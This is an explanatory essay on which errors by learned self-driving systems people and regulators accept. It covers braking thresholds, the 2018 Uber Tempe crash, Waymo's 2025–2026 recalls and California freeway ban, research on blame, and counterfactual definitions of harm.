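# Acceptable and unacceptable errors in learned driving systems

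## Errors, hazards and harm in a learned driving system

A learned driving system is software that drives a vehicle and gets some or all of its behaviour from training on data. Engineers give the software recorded or simulated driving, score what it does, and adjust it until the scores improve, rather than writing out each response by hand. Waymo's robotaxis, for example, already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and the company gives their driverless mileage in the title of *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

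An error here is any departure from correct perception or correct driving, whether or not anyone gets hurt. People tolerate some errors and find others outrageous, and a count of crashes does not separate the two. A car that stops for a shadow is a nuisance, but many parents would not forgive one that drives past a school bus with its stop arm out, even if no child was near. Whether engineers can build that sense of which errors are acceptable into software trained from data, and how anyone could check that they had succeeded, depends on where errors come from and what happens after them.

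### Two designs

The older design splits driving into modules. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a class such as "pedestrian". Prediction estimates where each object will go in the next few seconds. The planner then chooses a trajectory, the sequence of positions and speeds that the car will follow. Engineers can read each module's output, so they can usually trace a mistake to the module that made it. However, mistakes can also pass from one module to the next. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how later stages amplify noise from perception.

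Two crashes involving the robotaxi company Cruise show errors at different points in the driving system. Missy Cummings, an automation researcher who had worked at the US road safety regulator, describes both in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023). The first, in June 2022, resulted from a prediction error. A Cruise car began a left turn, predicted that an oncoming Prius would also turn, and stopped in the middle of the intersection. The Prius was going too fast to turn and hit the Cruise car. In March 2023 another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. The lidar had located the bus correctly, but a model that assumed the dimensions of an ordinary bus rejected the lidar data.

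The newer design is the end-to-end model, a single network that maps sensor input directly to a trajectory or to steering and braking. It can make the same mistakes, such as failing to register a pedestrian or responding as if a car were about to turn. But it need not produce a list of objects in which an engineer could see the error, which may show only in the path the car takes. Hu and colleagues name this opacity as a main weakness, together with poor performance in rare situations that the training data hardly cover. Some recent versions, called vision-language-action models, build the network on a language model so that it can also describe a scene and give reasons.

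Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, explained the company's switch away from readable modules by saying that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. A hand-written planner needs a number for how much braking a passenger should tolerate to give a cyclist more room. A network can learn such a number from examples, but then nobody knows exactly what the number is.

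In practice the designs have moved towards each other. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with a fast component that fuses sensor data, a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes, and a decoder that generates trajectories. Waymo trains the system end to end, but keeps readable objects in the middle and a separate layer that checks every proposed trajectory. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, defended this caution in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying in remarks about competitors that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". Understanding AI suggests that the differences may be smaller than either side admits, and points out that the start-up Wayve advertises a single end-to-end model but includes a "safety expert sub-system" in its diagram.

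### From error to harm

A hazard is a situation in which an error could lead to harm. The international standards covered in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) define harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A more general definition is making someone worse off than a stated baseline, but the choice of baseline is disputed. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Because no moving vehicle is free of all risk, engineers treat safety as freedom from unacceptable risk.

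Nolte and colleagues link these terms in a causal chain. A car that fails to slow down endangers nobody on an empty road. If a pedestrian is near, the same failure becomes a hazardous event, and harm follows only if nothing brings the event under control. The probability of harm thus depends on how often the error occurs, how much of its time the car spends where the error matters, and how likely recovery is.

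Some arithmetic shows how much the second and third of these factors matter. Suppose a car travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) fails to detect a pedestrian for half a second, covering 7 metres in that time. The deceleration needed to stop within a distance d is v²/2d. If the pedestrian was 60 metres away when the lapse began, the required braking rises from 1.6 to 1.8 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice. If the pedestrian was 15 metres away, the same lapse raises the required braking from 6.5 to about 12 m/s². Tyres on a dry road manage roughly 10 m/s², so the car hits the pedestrian.

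Most real perception errors resemble the first case. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) ran three detection systems on two public collections of recorded driving and calculated how hard the car would have had to brake or swerve because of each error. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the study's thresholds for a critical error. One system failed to detect a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, but the required braking never exceeded 2.4 m/s². Many of the errors above the thresholds were also harmless. In one of the collections, about 90% of the missed cars that counted as critical were off to the side of the car's path. Because recorded traffic cannot react, the study measures how much room was left and does not count collisions.

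Even a much more serious missed detection does not always cause a collision. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), simulated attacks hid the vehicle ahead on a highway from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, which delayed emergency braking. Although the scenario was designed to go wrong, only 27.3% of runs ended in a collision.

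### False alarms, misses and when to brake

A perception system can miss a real object or raise a false alarm by detecting one that isn't there. The evidence is rarely conclusive, so engineers must set a confidence threshold above which the car brakes. As Hackaday explained in 2018, a lower threshold causes more needless braking, a higher one causes more missed cyclists, and no setting eliminates both problems.

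Decision theory gives a formula for the threshold. Let p be the probability that a person is ahead, C_false the cost of a needless stop and C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a real person. Assume that braking for a real person prevents the harm and costs nothing worth counting. Braking then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and carrying on has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The car should brake when carrying on costs more:

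p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Rearranged, this becomes

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If failing to brake for a person is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should brake whenever the probability that someone is there exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. So it should brake even when it is 99.8% likely that nobody is there.

A threshold this low is meant to protect people, but it can make the car stop needlessly many times an hour. Suppose one in every 10,000 objects the system has to judge is a person in the car's path, and the detector flags 99% of those people and, wrongly, 1% of everything else. Out of 10,000 objects it flags about one person and 100 harmless things, so a flagged object is a person about 1% of the time. That is ten times the threshold, so the car brakes at every flag. If it meets 1,000 objects an hour, it stops needlessly about ten times an hour. These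 stops are correct under the formula, which treats 100 needless stops as only a tenth as bad as one miss. To reduce them to one in ten hours, the detector would have to flag only 0.01% of harmless objects instead of 1%, without missing more people.

Better perception reduces the number of harmless things that exceed the threshold, without changing the threshold itself. A cautious planner is no substitute for it. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) argues that a planner can reliably avoid obstacles that perception has missed only by becoming overly conservative. The problem is not fully solved even in ordinary cars. In November 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed giving carmakers until September 2031, two years longer than planned, to meet a stricter standard for automatic emergency braking. Its administrator said the technology had "not progressed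 as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

The harm from a false alarm also varies. When NHTSA began investigating needless braking by heavy trucks in 2023, it had hundreds of reports, of which 24 involved a crash and one involved a death, according to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*. Tesla's "phantom braking" turned out milder. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed that investigation in 2026 after finding a low demonstrated safety risk and a fall in incidents to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. If a sudden stop in front of close-following traffic does ten times as much harm as one on an empty street, the threshold there rises from 0.1% to about 1%.

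The formula also assumes the car must brake now or not at all, but a real car can slow down slightly and wait a moment for better evidence. In 2018 one company built a crude form of waiting into its test cars.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a modified Volvo controlled by an experimental driving system, with one human operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the system classified Herzberg from the moment it first detected her.

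| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
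| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors had Herzberg in view throughout. But whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new, stationary objects. When a classification held briefly, the software assigned the usual goal for that class, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a lane is to continue along it. The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough to predict her path, because the design did not give pedestrians a goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a continuous series of observations of the same pedestrian.

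The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² or for an equally abrupt change in braking. The software then began what Uber called action suppression, in which it held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. It could not, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

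Uber had in effect given priority to avoiding false alarms and relied on the operator to respond to hazards the system missed. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause before braking might be reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining that pause with a design that would not brake if braking could only make a crash less severe. It also objected that Uber had removed a backup by switching off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

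Still, the deliberate delay took up only one of the 5.6 seconds. The software had already gone 4.4 seconds without registering an emergency. No braking threshold would have made the car brake in that time, because the formula depends on the probability that a person is about to be in the way, and the system kept predicting that nobody would be. Uber afterwards made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians who cross anywhere, and removed action suppression. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

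### Three senses of "understanding"

Cummings wrote in 2023 that the AI in cars cannot "understand" a situation or its context. Whether that was true then, or is true now, depends on what it would mean for a system to understand an unacceptable error, and "understand" can mean at least three things.

In the weakest sense, a system understands that an error is unacceptable if it avoids the error in familiar cases. For example, it stops for people on crosswalks in light and traffic like those it trained on. Mileage and crash records mostly measure this kind of understanding. But familiarity with a place guarantees little. Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing midblock.

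A stronger sense requires the system to avoid the error in new cases, and for the right reason. The right reason to brake for Herzberg was that a person was walking into the car's path, whether or not she was at a crosswalk or had a bicycle. Because a system can also get a new case right by luck, a tester has to change the features that should matter, then those that should not, and see which changes alter the driving. When violations continue after a repair, the software may have learned particular scenes rather than the rule. Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026) reports that Waymo cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses after a repair, though NHTSA is still investigating the cause.

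In the most demanding sense, the system can state the reason, and its action depends on that reason. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle with clear lanes beside it. Geometry alone would let the car through, but the vision-language model can send a signal that prompts it to take another route. If such a system also reported "fire ahead", the report would count as its reason only if the car would have driven on had there been no fire. If the car would have turned round anyway, the report would describe the scene but not explain the action, and a reader could not tell this from the wording. Waymo also considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control, so in its design the split-second decision to brake for someone stepping out from behind a parked van comes from a part of the system that gives no reasons in words.

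## Which driving mistakes people and regulators refuse to accept

Passengers judge a car partly by the explanations it gives, even when these have no effect on its driving. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) showed 232 people in the United States short videos of a simulated automated car. Each participant watched nine scenarios, such as a pedestrian crossing a foggy street, three times each. The car drove well and in the same way all three times, and only the explanation, shown on the dashboard and spoken by a synthetic voice, changed.

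Participants heard a voice explain what the car was doing and why. Some explanations were accurate, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Some gave the right action but the wrong reason, such as a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. Others got both wrong, such as announcing a merge to the right while the car was slowing down. Participants rated their confidence in the car's driving from 0 to 10. The average was 5.16 with accurate explanations, 3.68 when only the reason was wrong, and 2.84 when both were wrong. The share of answers in which people preferred to rely on the car rather than take control was 36.5%, 24.3% and 16%, in the same order. When the announced action was wrong, confidence was about 0.45 points lower if following the announcement would have caused an accident.

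Participants had some reason to lose confidence in the car, although Kaufman and colleagues call the drop surprising because the driving never changed. A wrong explanation is some evidence that the car has misread the road, and a passenger who has watched it for half a minute has little other evidence. In the Tempe crash, wrong labels had led to wrong predictions. The size of the effect is less certain. Participants averaged 23.6 years old, nearly three-quarters were women, and nobody sat in a moving car. Seeing the same scene with three different explanations also makes the errors easy to notice. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier work in which non-experts tended not to notice an AI system's wrong explanations, but driving may be different because anyone watching can tell a cyclist from a pedestrian.

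### Blame and demanded safety

Experiments on blame after a crash suggest that people can be quite lenient with machines. Awad et al. (2020) had people read about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a standby driver who could override the main one, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

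In some stories the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver swerved into the pedestrian. In the first study, making the mistake added 64 points to a driver's rating, while being human added about 2, which was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. In other stories the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the standby driver failed to step in, so both had made a mistake. Participants blamed the human more than the machine for these shared mistakes in all five studies, but the gap varied a great deal.

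| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human when both erred (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3 (a choice between hitting one person and hitting five) | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size is uncertain because the study with by far the most participants found the smallest gap.

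People blamed the machine less when a human shared control. In the second study, a fully automated car that hit a pedestrian got an average rating of 75.6. The rating fell to 59.5 when a human was on standby, and to 48.5 when the human was the main driver and the machine was on standby. Awad and Levine worry that juries will therefore be too lenient toward faulty automation in cars with shared control. The Tempe crash fits this pattern. Press coverage focused on the distracted operator, and a county prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal charges. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has no human driver to share the blame.

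Surveys find that people hold self-driving cars to a much stricter safety standard than human-driven ones. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various frequencies of traffic deaths and injuries from either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. For the same share of people to accept them, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe. About half of the respondents wanted a risk roughly a hundred times lower than today's.

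Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, who also co-authored the blame experiments, proposed two psychological causes for such demands in *How safe is safe enough?* (2021). The first is that most people think they drive better than average. Someone who believes they crash half as often as the average driver will regard an automated car that matches the average as twice as dangerous as driving themselves. The other cause is a general distrust of algorithms, which would remain even if people judged their own driving accurately.

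So people appear too lenient towards machines in one set of studies and very demanding in the other. Part of this conflict arises because the researchers asked different questions. Awad and Levine told participants who had made which mistake in a single crash, whereas Liu and colleagues asked what rate of harm people would accept in advance, without describing any mistake. A person can, without contradiction, blame a machine no more than a human for the same error and still refuse to allow it on the road until it makes far fewer errors. The demand for a hundredfold improvement also seems inconsistent with how people behave, since they already pay to ride in robotaxis that nobody has shown to be that safe.

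Neither kind of study compares one driving mistake with another. A pedestrian dies in every blame story, and the surveys give only frequencies. The recent record of Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, includes several kinds of mistake and almost no injuries, so it better shows what people object to besides harm.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 Waymo widely deployed a software release that changed how its cars predicted what other road users were about to do. Waymo's defect filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains that the software already had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, which Waymo had defined to include school buses. With the new predictions, a car waiting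 for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a stopped school bus and then drove past it. An Atlanta television station broadcast video of another case that month, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. According to a district letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, one car passed the bus "while the student was still in the road".

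Waymo installed a fix on every car between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 driving systems on 10 December. Such a recall formally reports a defect and its repair, and the cars can stay on the road. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better." But BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin district had already counted at least five violations after Waymo told it about a fix. Some of those may have happened before the update reached every car.

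On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA is separately investigating a January collision with a child in Santa Monica.

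It is hard to tell from this how well the repair worked, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while nearly a year passed between the repair and the query. A majority of incidents could fall in the longer period even if the rate had dropped sharply. The total would help, but NHTSA has kept it confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo's figure also has a weakness, since citations miss some violations, and the first event it identified did not lead to one.

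### A flooded road and closed freeway lanes

The flooding recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and kept going. The water swept the car away in San Antonio, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

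Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in May. As an interim remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads that were likely to flood. Cars would then encounter deep water less often, but the company was still developing the final remedy. Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

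Meanwhile, Waymo's cars had begun to enter closed freeway lanes. In Phoenix, they drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in the Bay Area that month, told CBS News that his car sped up among the construction signs and lights, and that he told his fiancée they were going to die there. Police chased the car until it left the freeway.

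Waymo stopped freeway service and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company said its software may have failed to recognise the construction zones, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The software update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

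The mistakes recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises recall 26E086, which lists eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three more cars drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 events.

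California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited three cars that entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November, and another that tried the next day to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

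Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed the closed-lane recall, which covers 4,488 vehicles and still had no final remedy at the end of the month. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said it was working "diligently and responsibly" with officials to resume service.

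### What the reactions have in common

The number of collisions explains little about which mistakes people and regulators refuse to accept. Between December 2022 and 2024, NHTSA received 16 reports of Waymo cars hitting gates, chains and similar barriers, all without injuries. CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers* reports that Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025 and had already replaced the software on the whole fleet by then. A second recall on 19 November 2026 also followed a collision. A Waymo had obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had finished that update two weeks before the recall. The mistake that got the cars banned from freeways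 had not caused a reported collision.

| Mistake | Reported collisions | People most exposed | Came back after a fix | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains, 2022 to 2024 | 16 | Passengers | Not reported | Investigation, recall |
| Passing stopped school buses, from 2025 | None in the recall filing | Children | Yes | Citations, investigation, recall, query into the fix |
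| Driving into flood water, 2026 | None, but one car lost | Passengers | Unclear | Recall |
| Entering closed freeway lanes, 2026 | None in October and November | Road workers | Yes | Two recalls, state freeway ban |
| Misreading an officer's directions, 2026 | One | Other traffic at the intersection | Not reported | Recall |

Danger to vulnerable people is part of the explanation. The DMV's statement mentioned the construction workers in the closed lanes, and the Austin letter stressed the student in the road. In the simulator study, participants' comfort with relying on the car was 0.43 points lower for each extra point of perceived harm in a scenario. Once the analysis allowed for danger, participants were more willing to rely on the car in harder scenarios. A wrong reason reduced comfort less in dangerous scenarios than in mild ones, perhaps because comfort was already low in the dangerous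 ones. Danger to others cannot explain the flood recall, because the only known loss was an empty car.

Another explanation, from Rivers, is that ordinary drivers reliably stop for a police officer and stay off the shoulder. This is partly true, but people make some of these mistakes too. Before deciding on the 2025 recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. In April 2024 a Waymo pulled over in a coned-off area near a San Francisco freeway ramp, and human drivers and other Waymos followed it into the closure, according to the company's account in The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024).

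The way the mistake happened seems harder to forgive. A distracted driver may fail to see a stop arm, but Waymo's car had slowed or stopped for the bus and then gave more weight to getting out of the bus's way. In the flood, the car had detected the water and drove on more slowly. Wrong priorities may also explain some of the construction-zone entries, although the cars in Phoenix failed to recognise the closures at all. A fully alert human who made the first two mistakes would seem not to know what a stop arm is for or what deep water does to a car, and better sensors would not fix that lack of understanding.

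Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers according to the data, but that they often "can't understand context." The school-bus case suggests one thing this could mean. The software had registered the bus and responded to it, so in one sense it had the context it needed, but it lacked the rule that waiting for children matters more than letting the bus go.

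A clear legal duty makes these mistakes easier to punish. A school district can use recordings to count the cars that pass an extended stop arm, without estimating the risk to a child, and police can write tickets. These violations may get more attention than equally dangerous mistakes that break no specific rule, such as following a cyclist slightly too closely, because they are easier to record. But in the flood recall, a company and a regulator treated a mistake as a defect without any such rule.

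An average error rate hides the risk that many cars in a fleet will make the same mistake together. Suppose ten cars pass a road closure in one night and each has a 1% chance of driving into it. If they err independently, roughly as ten human drivers would, the chance that three or more drive in is about 1 in 8,800. If they share software and either all misread the closure or none do, the chance that all ten drive in is 1 in 100. The expected number of cars in the closure is 0.1 in both cases, but a work crew is almost 90 times as likely to meet three or more in a night in the second. Real fleets fall between these extremes, since each car arrives at a different moment and sees a slightly different scene. Still, seven cars entered construction lanes in the Bay Area on a single day in May.

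The state probably banned Waymo's cars from freeways because the problem recurred after a fix. Waymo's filings list 13 construction-zone events for April and May and 11 closed-lane events for October and November, so the number of events had not risen. Waymo withdrew its cars voluntarily in May, but in November the state ordered them off the freeways, and the DMV noted that the new incidents came after corrective action for the earlier ones. This is the closest comparison in the record between responses to the same mistake with and without a failed fix, but it is imperfect because a video of a Waymo car trying to pass the highway patrol had gone viral just before the order.

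There is a good reason for a regulator to care about this. Suppose it is 80% confident that a repair works. It expects a 10% chance of another incident in the next few months if the repair does work, and a 90% chance if it doesn't. One new incident reduces its confidence to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 31%

The numbers are invented, but any similar numbers would give a large drop. The incident also casts doubt on the tests the company used to approve the repair, and the company would offer those same tests as evidence for the next repair.

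These cases cannot show how much each factor contributes. They come from one company, and the two that drew the most persistent official attention, school buses and closed lanes, combined the same factors: people were exposed, the rule was clear, several cars were involved and the problem seemed to recur. Researchers could separate the factors by describing the same harmless violation to different people and varying whether a child was nearby, whether the problem had been repaired before and whether a human was driving.

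### Bias or warning

Waymo can reasonably argue that the reactions are out of proportion. It says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and none of the 11 closed-lane events hurt anyone. In the school-bus filing, it pointed out that the sensors that detect pedestrians were working normally as its cars passed the buses. Waymo's growth also makes its record look worse than it is. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it expanded its fleet, but the Los Angeles Times calculated that the crash rate per mile was falling. A freeway ban could increase harm if it moves trips onto streets with more junctions and pedestrians, or into cars with worse drivers.

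The psychology gives this argument some support. People who overrate their own driving will ask too much of a machine, and the simulator participants marked down faultless driving. But Awad and Levine found hardly any difference between the blame given to a human and to a machine when only one of them had made a mistake. A simple prejudice against machines should have shown up in that comparison. However, the crashes were hypothetical, so we can infer little from it about how people react to a company they read about every week.

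The absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety. If every entry into a closed lane carried a 5% chance of a collision, there would still be a 57% chance of 11 entries without one. If the risk were 20% per entry, that chance would be about 9%. Even a risk well below 5% per entry would matter a great deal over a year of driving by thousands of cars, because road workers on foot can do little to protect themselves from a car at freeway speed.

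Working sensors also only partly solve the school-bus problem. Lidar cannot see through a bus, and a child who steps out from in front of one may appear when the car is already close. The danger depends on speed. Braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 5 mph stops in less than half a metre, but one at 25 mph needs about 9 metres, not counting any delay in detection. The stop-arm law removes the need to judge each case, and that protection is lost if a driving system passes a stopped bus whenever it judges that safe.

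Regulators therefore had sound reasons to treat these violations as warnings, and the charge of bias applies better to survey answers than to the freeway ban. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the ban "more of a firm hand than we've seen before" and thought it justified. Whether it was proportionate is harder to judge. Calculating a rate from the 11 events requires the number of freeway miles, and a fair comparison also requires data on how often human drivers enter coned-off lanes. A ban on driving near active closures might have been enough if Waymo could reliably identify them in advance, but its trouble with planned construction zones in Phoenix is a reason to doubt that it could.

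A good overall crash record does not remove the objection to errors that an attentive driver would avoid. Interconnects' *Tesla Autopilot's negligence and regulation* asks whether people should accept a system with a tenth as many deaths overall but twice as many that a human driver would always have prevented. If human drivers kill 100 people, 5 of them in ways that any attentive driver would have avoided, and an automated fleet replacing them kills 10, all in such ways, then 90 fewer people die. But at least some of those 10 would probably have been safe with human drivers, and their families could fairly say that the new cars killed them. Someone who counts only lives would choose the fleet, while someone who thinks that each of the 10 had a claim to ordinary care would want the company to fix those errors first, even if total deaths then fell more slowly.

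## Formal definitions of harm

The families in that example would be claiming that their relatives would have lived if a human had been driving. That claim is about something that never happened, so crash records can neither confirm nor refute it. Two groups of researchers have tried to define harm precisely enough for a computer to work with such claims, but they disagree about which baseline to use.

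### Causal models and counterfactuals

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for how each one depends on the others. A small model of emergency braking might contain the car's speed, the distance at which a pedestrian appears, the moment the brakes come on, the grip of the road and the speed at impact, with a rule for calculating the impact speed from the other four. Some variables, such as the grip of the road, get their values from outside the model. Once those values are fixed, the rules determine the values of all the other variables.

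A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose a car hit a pedestrian at 10 mph and an investigator wants to know whether braking half a second sooner would have prevented the collision. The investigator works out the road's grip from how quickly the car slowed, then recalculates the outcome with the earlier braking and everything else unchanged. This calculation uses the grip of the road the car was actually on, whereas an ordinary prediction would average over all the roads it might have been on.

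*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a medical example to explain why outcome statistics cannot replace counterfactual reasoning. A disease kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, so counting survivors in a trial would not distinguish them. But half of the patients killed by the allergic reaction, or 10% of everyone who gets treatment 2, would have recovered untreated, while everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it too.

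### Counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues start from the most widely accepted philosophical definition, under which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off had nobody performed it. They replace "had nobody performed it" with a default action that the user of the definition must name, such as giving a placebo or leaving a human at the wheel. The harm from taking action a in circumstances x, with outcome y, is then

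h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here ā is the default action, y* is an outcome that the default might have produced in this same case, and the sum runs over all these outcomes. U is utility, a number for how well off the person is. The formula averages how much better off the person would have been under the default. The "max" counts cases in which they would have been worse off as zero, so that gains in some possible cases cannot cancel harm in others. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. To estimate harm before acting, one averages h over the action's possible outcomes.

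Richens and colleagues prove that these quantities fit together in a simple way:

expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default = expected benefit − expected harm

For any pair of actual and default outcomes, the difference in utility is either a gain, which counts as benefit, or a loss, which counts as harm. Averaging over all pairs proves the theorem. A system that only maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit.

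Suppose a human driver faces 100 conflicts, meaning situations that end in a crash unless someone reacts well, and crashes in 10 of them. Software A would prevent 5 of those crashes and add none. Software B would prevent 8 but crash in 3 conflicts that the human would have handled safely. A crash has utility 0, a safe outcome has utility 1, and the default is to leave the human driving.

| | Human | Software A | Software B |
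|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 100 conflicts | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Human crashes prevented | – | 5 | 8 |
| New crashes added | – | 0 | 3 |
| Expected utility per conflict | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Expected benefit per conflict | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Expected harm per conflict | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

Both programs improve on the human by 0.05, in B's case because 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05. To separate them, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm from the utility:

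V = U − λh

The number λ (lambda) is the degree of harm aversion. Software A scores 0.95 for every λ, and software B scores 0.95 − 0.03λ, so A is preferable whenever λ is above zero.

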